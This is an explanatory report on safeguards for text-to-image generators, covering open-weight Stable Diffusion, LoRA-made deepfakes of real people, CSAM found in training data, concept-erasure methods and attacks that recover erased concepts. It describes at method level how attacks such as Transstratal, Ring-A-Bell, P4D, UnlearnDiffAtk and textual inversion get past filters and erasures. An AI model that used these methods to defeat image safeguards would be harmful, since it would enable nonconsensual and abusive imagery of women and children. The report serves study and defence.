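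More layers also produce more false alarms. If a filter and a checker each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet and flag a picture if either one does. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of only 0.665 for this pair on the categories it covers.

An attacker who learns from each response can search for prompts that get past all the safeguards together. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes such a search. They report that earlier attacks, designed to beat one safeguard at a time, were largely ineffective against a combination of prompt filter, concept erasure and image checker. In the new attack, a language model writes candidate prompts meant to get past every layer. The program keeps the most successful ones, varies and recombines them, and tests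 the results, with only black-box access to the target. The average attack success rate was 85.6% across 14 generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney, and 17 safety modules.

If three layers made independent errors, each would have to miss about 95% of these prompts to produce that rate. Either each layer was almost useless against the prompts, or the prompts exploited weaknesses that the layers shared. Xie and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their figure applies to prompts selected by a search, so it does not contradict a much lower failure rate on a fixed list. But an operator who multiplies the miss rates of separately tested safeguards is likely to underestimate how often a persistent attacker can succeed.

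Operators can also make the search harder by revealing less about what the filter blocks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disciplined Diffusion* that every explicit refusal helps an attacker locate the filter's boundary. Their system finds the region of the image that contributes most to its similarity with a forbidden concept and changes only that region. If dogs were forbidden, a user whose picnic scene included a dog would get the picnic without the dog instead of an error message. However, the attacker can still see that the dog is missing, and a program that compares each returned image with its target could use that difference to continue the search.

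## Open weights and community-modified models, 2022 to 2026

A hosted service can withhold a picture because the user doesn't control the program that checks it. Stability AI gave users that control on 22 August 2022, when it put Stable Diffusion's weights online. The model ran on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

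The image checker H ran as a separate step after the generator G, so a user could delete it without changing the images G produced. Once the user removes both H and the prompt filter F, the rule for the hosted pipeline reduces to T(x) = G(x) for every prompt x.

In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI described the safety checker as included "by default" and said that users could readily adjust its parameters. Apart from the checker, the company relied on a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use. A licence can give a company grounds to sue, but Stability AI could not see what people generated on their own computers.

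### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its filtered training data

That November, the company removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to try a safeguard that users could not delete. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, on the reason: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work," here means sexual content.) A model that has learned both might combine them, so Mostaque wanted to remove one.

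The filter was a classifier that estimated the probability that a picture was unsafe. The version 2.1 model card hosted by Microsoft lists a threshold of 0.1, described there as conservative. At that threshold, the developers discard even a picture that the classifier rates 85% likely to be harmless.

Strict filters can remove many harmless training pictures. Suppose a developer has a million pictures, of which 20,000 show dogs, and a filter that catches 99% of the dog pictures but also wrongly removes 10% of the others. The filter would remove 19,800 dog pictures and 98,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would show wolves, foxes or people in parks, and the model would probably get worse at drawing those.

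Stability AI's filter sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company loosened the filter and trained the model further to produce version 2.1.

Users also complained about censorship. A moderator of a group that planned an unrestricted model argued that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Some other complaints arose because version 2.0 used a new text encoder. Mostaque said the encoder's training data contained far fewer celebrities and artists, so prompts that asked for a famous artist's style stopped working.

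Mostaque told critics that they could train the missing subjects back in, since adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. This was a good answer to the artists, but it also meant the safeguard would stop only people who did not retrain the model or download someone else's retrained version.

Many users stayed with the older model. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a paper on auditing shared models, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of all kinds. When Stable Diffusion 3 produced mangled bodies in 2024, 404 Media reported that some users again blamed the filtering of adult content. This was a guess, though the experience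 with version 2.0 makes it plausible.

### How a small file adds a subject

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of pictures. If it changes all the weights, the result is a new checkpoint, usually several gigabytes in size. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of them. For each weight matrix W that it corrects, the model uses

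W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B has 768 rows and 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 768 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 numbers, 48 times fewer. The drawback is that every column of BA is a weighted sum of the same eight columns of B, so the correction can shift the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

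A LoRA is often enough to make a model depict a particular person. The original model can already draw faces, bodies and light, so the LoRA only has to add what distinguishes that person. Hawkins and colleagues found that making one takes few pictures and a consumer-grade computer, so people with no public profile are also at risk.

LoRAs also make a removed subject easy to restore. A developer who wants a model trained without dog pictures must filter the entire dataset and train from scratch. One user can then train a LoRA on dog pictures and share it, and everyone else can add the file to their own copy of the model without collecting pictures or training anything. Fine-tuning can also restore a concept that developers erased by editing the weights.

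### What people made

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied how often people used these methods to copy real faces. On Civitai, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders labelled 80% of them as LoRAs. One person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A single user uploaded 975 of the models.

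The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, leaving out rarely downloaded ones. Flux is a family of open models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

| Base model | Variants labelled | Made to depict a real person | Share of these depicting women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 95.4% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 97.0% |

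For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, and download counts do not show what people did with the models. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had good reason to avoid "nude" because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people.

Some users paid for such models. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted with a reward between October 2023 and January 2025. Most asked for a LoRA, which the buyer and others could reuse, and the average reward for adult content was $6. The researchers confirmed that 323 requests sought a real person's likeness, 289 of them a woman's. Only 24 of the 323 were openly for adult content, although a buyer could use any of these LoRAs to make it.

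In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites and found 23,947 models advertised for a purpose that at least one major site restricts. About 95% of the models were LoRAs, 76% involved sex or nudity of any kind, and 38% infringed intellectual property, for example by copying protected characters. Only 935 offered a real person's likeness. That number can't be compared with the Oxford count, because the search methods differed and Civitai had banned such models in the meantime.

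Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models, using an automatic judge to score the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. On prompts in their own speciality, the modified models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for their base models. The gap is modest because the base models already produced many harmful images. Of the 1,141 full checkpoints in the study, 45 included the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

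### Child abuse material and "nudify" services

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) that the LAION-5B dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the dataset, which consists of more than 5 billion links to captioned web images, to train Stable Diffusion. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives a count of at least 1,008 images, or about one link in 5 million. LAION, the nonprofit that published the dataset, withdrew it and announced a safety review on its homepage (Gupta, 2024).

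Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Withdrawing the dataset prevented further downloads from LAION but did not affect existing copies or trained models. Stanford therefore asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, according to Fortune (2023).

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported that videos rose from 13 to 3,440, so video seems to account for all of the growth. The charity can count only what its analysts find,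 and these totals cannot be used to determine how much came from open models.

Commercial "nudify" services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, so customers do not have to run a model themselves. Although these services are hosted, they are designed to produce such images, so customers have no safeguard to jailbreak. Better filters at OpenAI or Google do not affect them, so restricting them is left to lawmakers and to the companies that provide their payments, advertising and web hosting.

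Ordinary businesses can also make modified models easier to use. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models they studied on two commercial services that generate images for customers, but they could not measure how much people used those models.

Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

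### Host rules and payment pressure

A site that hosts models can remove a file before more people download it. Until 2025, however, Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people on the site but allowed models that could produce them. Hugging Face required consent from the people depicted, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there and no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined.

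Civitai also enforced its rules unevenly. It marked requests for real people's likenesses with a notice that it allowed only non-sexual images. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones. The site banned requests for real people in August 2024, but they continued to appear.

Payment companies forced much larger changes in 2025. In April, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and demonetised content that showed real people (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor and had to stop taking card payments on 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month, it banned all models of real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe among its reasons (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major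 Blow*).

404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found a surge of copies on an archive site the day after the April rules took effect. In their data, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through that archive. The number of new restricted models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

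The ban on real people may still have helped. The 5,000 copies are about a seventh of the Celebrity models in the Oxford count, and anyone looking for one now has to know where to search. Other copies may survive elsewhere, so the ban probably achieved less than this fraction suggests.

Payment companies are also questionable regulators because they follow their own commercial rules. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade association, complained to 404 Media that Stripe banned sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that exploited their images.

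Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves harder to retrain. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on a forbidden subject, and then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning makes little progress. If L is the attacker's training loss and the attacker uses a LoRA, the developer looks for the W that solves:

maximise over W [minimum over A and B of L(W + BA)]

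The developer also has to keep the model good at everything else. The protection may fail if the attacker trains for longer or uses a method that the developer did not simulate. An attacker can also start from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has no such protection.

### The dispute over open release

Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that open releases let developers freely use and adapt a model for new applications. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* adds that researchers and authorities can inspect how an open model works. Research on image safeguards supports this second argument. Rando and colleagues could examine the Stable Diffusion checker directly, while Villa and colleagues had to study DALL·E's filters from the outside.

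Open models also let artists make lawful images of nudity or violence that a cautious company would refuse to generate. People can work on private pictures without uploading them, and they do not lose their tools when a company changes its rules or closes.

The main argument against open release is that a company cannot recall a checkpoint once millions of people have downloaded it, whereas it can repair a faulty filter on its own service. The harm also falls largely on people who had no say in the decision to release it, most of them women.

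Nobody can withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the decision to release another open model depends largely on how much harm it would add. The Oxford data suggest it could add a good deal. Uploads of Celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44.3% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were made to generate images of real people. Other causes may have contributed, but a clearly better open model does seem to attract new misuse. The case for caution is therefore strongest for models much more capable than the ones people can already download.

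## Erasing a concept from a model's weights, from 2023

Users could delete Stable Diffusion's image checker, so from 2023 researchers tried to build the safeguard into the generator. They edited a trained model's weights to stop it from drawing a chosen concept. If this works, it matters much less that users can remove the filters.

Editing also takes far less computing time than training a new model on cleaned data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU hours. The edits described below took from about two seconds to 90 minutes.

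### Steering during generation

An earlier method left the weights alone. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction to classifier-free guidance, for a text that lists unwanted content such as hate, violence and nudity. The program then computes

guided prediction = e(none) + s[e(prompt) − e(none) − g], where g = m[e(unsafe) − e(none)]

It sets m separately for each number in the latent grid. m is zero wherever the prompt is not pulling the picture towards the unsafe text, so most of a harmless picture should stay the same. In most settings the correction starts only after several denoising steps, once the composition is in place.

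To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched a public gallery of generated images for 26 keywords and collected the prompts behind the results. Software that scores text for toxicity flagged only 1.5% of these prompts. But when Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images from each, the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet flagged 39% of the images, so a filter for offensive wording would have missed the prompts behind most of the flagged images.

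At the strongest of its four settings, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of images that classifiers flagged as unsafe to 9%. This is roughly the classifiers' false-positive rate, so most of the images still flagged may have been safe. FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, but about 64% of the people in a user study rated the images at least as good as the originals.

The steering is an extra step in the program that runs the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it as easily as they can delete the checker.

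### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues trained the model to steer itself. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other changes. To erase "dog", the training program repeats four steps:

1. The changing copy starts from noise and partly denoises a picture for the prompt "dog".
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt "dog" and once without a prompt.
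3. The program combines the two predictions into a target.
4. It adjusts the changing copy so that its own prediction for "dog" moves closer to the target.

The target is the guidance formula with the sign reversed:

target = e(none) − h[e(dog) − e(none)]

The number h sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one position the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 for "dog". With h = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4.

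Guidance then magnifies the change. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction for "dog" is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. The edited model's is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3, provided its prediction without a prompt has not changed. The word "dog" now moves the picture away from dogs as strongly as it once moved it towards them. The developer needs no pictures of dogs for this, because the frozen copy already encodes what they look like.

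The result depends on which weights the program changes. One version, ESD-x, edits only the cross-attention layers, which respond to the words of the prompt. It mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits artists' styles. A second version, ESD-u, edits other layers, which help to draw an object even when the prompt does not mention it. The dog-free service would need ESD-u to prevent the dog that appeared in the family picnic when the prompt had not mentioned one.

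Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated one image for each I2P prompt. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original model and 134 from the edited one. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training data, produced 417 such images.

They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to identify what the edited models generated. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. For the English springer, a breed of dog, recognition fell from 92.5% to 6.2% when it was erased. A picture of a different spaniel would also have counted as a success, so this result does not show that the model had stopped generating dogs.

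Some erasures were shallow. The model with churches erased often left out the crosses but still drew the building, and the classifier recognised a church in 54.2% of its pictures. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly, but recognition of the other objects dropped from 75.8% to 49.4%.

A higher h removes more of the concept but does more damage to other images. In a test with nudity, the weakest setting, h = 1, removed 83% of cases and reduced the accuracy of object pictures by 7%. Raising h to 10 increased removal only to 92%, while the loss of accuracy rose to 34%.

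Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. Their tests used ordinary prompts and did not support such a strong claim. Other researchers soon recovered erased concepts.

### Giving the model something else to draw

ESD moves the model away from a concept without specifying a replacement. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) had the developer name one, called an anchor. In their main example, the concept to erase was Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, and the anchor was "cat".

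To erase Grumpy Cat, Concept Ablation first generates 1,000 ordinary cat pictures from 200 prompts. It then adds noise to a picture and trains the model to make the same prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as for the anchor, "a cute little cat". If the prediction for the anchor at some position is 0.5, the target is also 0.5, whereas ESD's target might be −0.4. An edit takes about five minutes. Kumari and colleagues had first tried making the model worse at predicting noise for the unwanted concept, but this also damaged the most closely related concepts.

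Choosing the anchor takes some thought. If the dog-free service mapped "dog" to "animal", the model might still draw a dog, since dogs are animals. "Cat" would be safer, but customers who asked for a dog might be confused to get a cat.

Both methods need repeated training steps. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculated the new weights directly. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices in the cross-attention layers that convert text embeddings into signals for the image. Let W₀ be such a matrix before the edit and W after it. For each concept in the erase list E, let c be its embedding and a the embedding of its anchor. For each concept in the preserve list P, let p be its embedding. UCE finds the W that solves:

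minimise over W: Σ_E ‖Wc − W₀a‖² + Σ_P ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

The first sum makes each erased concept produce its anchor's signal, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were. Because both terms are squared distances, ordinary linear algebra gives the exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W₀acᵀ + Σ_P W₀ppᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ppᵀ)⁻¹

A toy example shows why erasing one concept also affects related ones. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0), "park" at (0, 1) and "wolf" at (0.8, 0.6). The original matrix is the single row (0.8, 0.3), so "dog" produces a signal of 0.8, "park" 0.3 and "wolf" 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82. The operator wants "dog" to produce the anchor's signal of 0.5 and "park" to stay at 0.3. The solution, W = (0.5, 0.3), meets both conditions exactly, but it also lowers the signal for "wolf" to 0.58, which the operator did not ask for.

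If the operator adds "wolf" to the preserve list, W has to satisfy three constraints with only two numbers. The best compromise is about (0.60, 0.37). "Wolf" recovers only to 0.70, "park" shifts to 0.37, and "dog" ends at 0.60, so "dog" is erased less thoroughly. Real matrices have far more entries to adjust, but a long list of similar concepts can still create such conflicts.

The UCE paper reports that an edit takes under a minute. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and measured the quality of images generated from unrelated captions. With 100 artists erased, FID was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, but with 500 it rose to 72.40, a severe loss of quality. These scores do not measure how thoroughly the artists' styles were removed.

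### What the later methods change

Many later methods combine these ideas or apply them to other parts of the model. MACE (2024) trains a LoRA for each concept and merges the LoRAs into the model with a closed-form calculation, as Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. SalUn (2023) uses gradients to select the weights that matter most for the concept, then fine-tunes the model. *Receler* (2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added part on the same target as ESD.

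Another option is to edit the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the encoder's first block. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that an edited CLIP encoder also works in other generators that use CLIP. But users can just as easily put the unedited encoder back.

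Training-free methods, including Safe Latent Diffusion, intervene while the model runs. Some move the prompt's embedding away from the unwanted concept, and others change the signal inside cross-attention. These methods are easy to adjust, whereas an edit to the weights gives everyone the same limits. Schramowski and colleagues pointed out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. A hosted service could apply a training-free method at a different strength for each.

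Broad concepts are difficult for both groups. Cai and colleagues found that when existing methods were used to erase "violence", they mainly removed blood and left gunfights and riots. They argue that a single direction in the embedding space cannot represent so varied a concept. Their training-free method therefore stores several directions and steers away from whichever is closest to the prompt. On I2P, Q16 flagged 35.6% of images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12.2% with ESD and 5.2% with the new method.

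### One hundred celebrities in 4.3 seconds

In May 2026, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, proposed a different kind of edit. UCE in effect adds a correction to W. Sun and colleagues multiply W by a rotation Q instead:

W = QW₀, with QᵀQ = I

A rotation changes the direction of each column of the matrix but not its length or its angles to the other columns. The choice of a rotation came from a small experiment with the concept "cat". Halving the weights hardly affected the pictures, rotating all columns together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the pictures. This suggests that a concept depends mostly on the columns' directions, and picture quality on the angles between them. As with UCE, linear algebra gives the best rotation without training.

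They then used several methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran a face-recognition program on images from the edited models to detect the erased celebrities and 100 others. In the table, FID measures how much the edited models' images for ordinary captions differ from the original model's.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | FID | Time |
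|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.2% | 97.5% | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 0.8% | 11.1% | 18.29 | 90 min |
| ESD | 18.8% | 24.2% | 17.24 | 30 min |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 28.07 | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 20.92 | 30 min |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 18.40 | 5.0 s |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.33 | 4.3 s |

The 4.3 seconds are for one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and exclude a three-second calculation that the developer does once and can reuse. The improvement is small over SPEED, another closed-form method, but very large over the methods of 2023. Concept Ablation removed nearly all the targets but also most of the other celebrities, and ESD was not much better.

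FID scores barely reflected this. ESD had the best FID in the table, even though its edited model could draw few recognisable celebrities. FID was computed on ordinary captions, which rarely involve celebrities, so a low score is weak evidence that an erasure has spared the concepts closest to its target.

Results for the older methods also depend heavily on the settings other researchers use. In a separate test by Sun and colleagues on everyday objects, Concept Ablation erased almost nothing, and a classifier still recognised the target in 97.7% of pictures. Kumari and colleagues had reported successful erasures with the method, so the settings may have been poorly suited to this test.

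Erasing a concept still often damages closely related ones. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, write that protecting someone like Will Smith while erasing Barack Obama "remains unsolved". They tested every method without giving it the list of people it was supposed to spare, which is fair because a developer cannot list everything users might want to draw.

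Chatthee and colleagues address this by limiting how far the erased concept moves. The edited signal for "dog" must differ from the old one by a set amount but keep at least 40% of its original similarity to an anchor such as "animal", so a similarity of 0.9 may not fall below 0.36. For celebrities, artistic styles and copyrighted characters, they report a better balance between erasure and preservation than earlier methods achieved. For nudity, their method only matched the best existing one.

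### Newer generators and commercial use

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Its denoising network is a U-Net, which newer generators such as FLUX have replaced with a transformer. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues had to edit other layers that process the prompt. Both they and Chatthee's team show successful erasures on FLUX, but their main comparisons use the older model.

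Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tested concept erasure on the newer generators Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, which builds images by predicting tokens rather than by diffusion. All three have a narrow layer through which information from the text encoder must pass. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a small network that does the same job but splits the information into separate features. The developer can then switch off the features that respond to a concept such as "dog". On FLUX, BLOCK removed artistic styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than competing methods.

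Kumar and colleagues call BLOCK non-removable because the generator cannot run without the replaced layer. However, anyone who has the original FLUX weights could copy the old layer back. Users can likewise undo any edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4, since the unedited model is still easy to download. Erasure can restrict users only if the developer applies it before first releasing the weights, and these experiments all used models that were already public.

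It is unclear whether any company uses concept erasure in a product. Cai and colleagues call it "extensively utilized in image generation", but they give no example with the claim. OpenAI does not list it among the safeguards for Images 2.5. Researchers at Adobe helped develop Concept Ablation, and one at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, worked on Orthogonal Concept Erasure, but this does not show that either company uses concept erasure in its products. A hosted service has less need for erasure because its users cannot remove its filters.

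## Recovering erased concepts, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2023, researchers had recovered erased objects and painting styles from models edited with ESD and similar methods. Depending on the test, the tester may change the words of the prompt, its embedding, the starting noise or the model's weights. Erased concepts usually return more often when the tester has more freedom, but that freedom also lets the tester supply more information about the concept, which makes it harder to tell whether the edited model had retained it.

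### Prompts written without the edited model

Ring-A-Bell, an attack that Tsai, Hsu and colleagues published in 2023, needs only a text encoder. The program takes pairs of prompts that differ in whether they mention the concept and averages the differences between their embeddings:

v = average of [E(prompt with a dog) − E(same prompt without a dog)]

It then adds a multiple of v to the embedding of an ordinary prompt and searches for a string whose embedding is close to the sum.

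In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten everyday subjects using ESD, UCE (which calculates the new weights directly) and Receler (which adds a small trained part to the model). They then used an object detector to check for the erased subject in pictures made from plain prompts and from Ring-A-Bell prompts.

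| Method | Ten subjects, plain prompts | Ten subjects, Ring-A-Bell | Dog, plain prompts | Dog, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.1% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% | 22.7% | 79.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% | 6.0% | 22.7% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The model generated a dog from prompts that contained only text, so ESD must have hidden the concept without removing it.

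Receler probably held up so well because its developers had trained it against adversarial prompts. It did much worse than its average on cars, which still appeared in 50.7% of its pictures with plain prompts and in 78.9% with Ring-A-Bell. Weng and colleagues suspect that cars are harder to erase because they vary so much in appearance.

### Prompts computed from gradients

Prompting4Debugging (P4D) and UnlearnDiffAtk, two attacks from 2023, use white-box access to the edited model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, a paper on a newer erasure method, give one general objective for both. The program looks for a prompt c that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model does for the erased concept:

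minimise over c: average of ‖e_edited(c) − e_original(church)‖²

Suppose the original model predicts 0.8 at one position for "church". The edited model predicts 0.1 there for one candidate string and 0.7 for another. The squared errors are 0.49 and 0.01, so the program keeps the second string and looks for small changes that reduce the error further. If the predictions match throughout denoising, the edited model will draw the church the original would have drawn.

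P4D uses this objective unchanged. UnlearnDiffAtk replaces the original model's prediction with the noise added to a picture of a church, so it needs only the edited model and the picture.

Li and colleagues erased churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. P4D recovered them for 70% of the prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk for 60%. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with UCE, P4D recovered it for 100% of the prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk for 96%. The percentages are consistent with 50 prompts per concept, so small differences between methods mean little.

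These attacks can change only a few tokens, so their successes are strong evidence that the concept remained in the model. One token from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 carries at most 15.6 bits of information, and five carry at most 78 bits. That is far too little to describe what a church looks like, so the rest has to come from the model.

P4D is less impressive as a practical threat because it requires predictions from the original model, and anyone who has that model can already use it to generate the erased concept. UnlearnDiffAtk does not need the original model, so it could also work when the developer has never released the unedited weights.

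### A new word for the erased concept

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) gave the tester more freedom in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used textual inversion, a technique for personalising a generator. The user supplies some pictures of a subject, and the program invents a word for it. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the new word's embedding v changes:

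minimise over v: average of ‖ε − e(x_t, "a photo of v")‖²

This is the ordinary training loss from the first section, applied to a single embedding. The resulting embedding need not resemble that of any real word, so the search can find embeddings that no typed prompt would produce.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, ran this attack on models with the concept "garbage truck" erased. With plain prompts, a classifier recognised a garbage truck in 3.2% of ESD's pictures and in none of UCE's or Concept Ablation's. With a learned embedding, all three methods failed more than 92% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk, which computes prompts, had succeeded only 40.0% of the time against ESD, 16.8% against UCE and 3.1% against Concept Ablation. A developer who tested Concept Ablation only with computed prompts would therefore have greatly overestimated its robustness.

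Weng and colleagues found much the same with their ten subjects. Learned embeddings brought the subject back in 91.1% of pictures after erasure with ESD, 90.4% with UCE and 56.0% with Receler. After erasure with Receler, dogs appeared in 2% of pictures made with plain prompts and 92% of those made with learned embeddings.

Embeddings learned on the unedited model and then used on the edited ones gave lower rates: 41.2% for ESD, 35.7% for UCE and 12.4% for Receler. Adding slight noise to the reference pictures before learning the embedding raised ESD's rate to 74.0%. An embedding learned on the original model cannot exploit peculiarities of the edited weights, so if it still produces a dog, the edited model probably kept much of what the original used to draw one.

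### Starting from a picture of the concept

A generator normally starts from random noise and denoises it into a picture. Inversion runs the denoising steps in reverse on an existing picture, producing noise from which the model can approximately reconstruct it. Editing tools use inversion to change part of a photograph while keeping the rest.

Weng and colleagues inverted pictures of the erased subjects on each edited model, then denoised the result with an empty prompt. The subject reappeared in 92.9% of pictures from models edited with ESD, 94.9% with UCE and 94.4% with Receler. For dogs, all three rates were at least 98%.

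These rates are among the highest in the study but are its weakest evidence about what the models retained after erasure. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. The compressed picture is exactly the same size, so the starting noise can encode the whole picture of the dog. A model never trained on pictures of dogs might also reconstruct it by undoing the steps that produced the noise. Weng and colleagues did not test such a model.

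The empty prompt also bypasses much of the edit. UCE changes how the model converts text into signals for the image, so it has little effect without text. When the program ran inversion on the original model and denoising on the edited one, UCE still let through 95.2%, compared with 57.3% for ESD and 79.0% for Receler. With the subject's name as the prompt, UCE's rate fell to 34.7%.

Inversion is still a problem for services that let users edit uploaded pictures. A customer who uploads a picture of a dog can get a dog back, whether or not the model retains the concept. Weng and colleagues propose a defence, IRECE, which uses cross-attention at one denoising step to find the region associated with "dog" and replaces that region with fresh noise. This cut the recovery rate for the ten subjects from 92.9% to 35.1% with ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% with UCE. But as with Safe Latent Diffusion,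 people who run the model themselves can remove the defence.

### Training the edited model further

A tester who is allowed to change the weights can try to train the erased concept back in. George and colleagues (2025), cited by Weng and colleagues, revived erased concepts by fine-tuning on a few samples. This result alone is not surprising, since people can add new subjects to a model with a small LoRA file.

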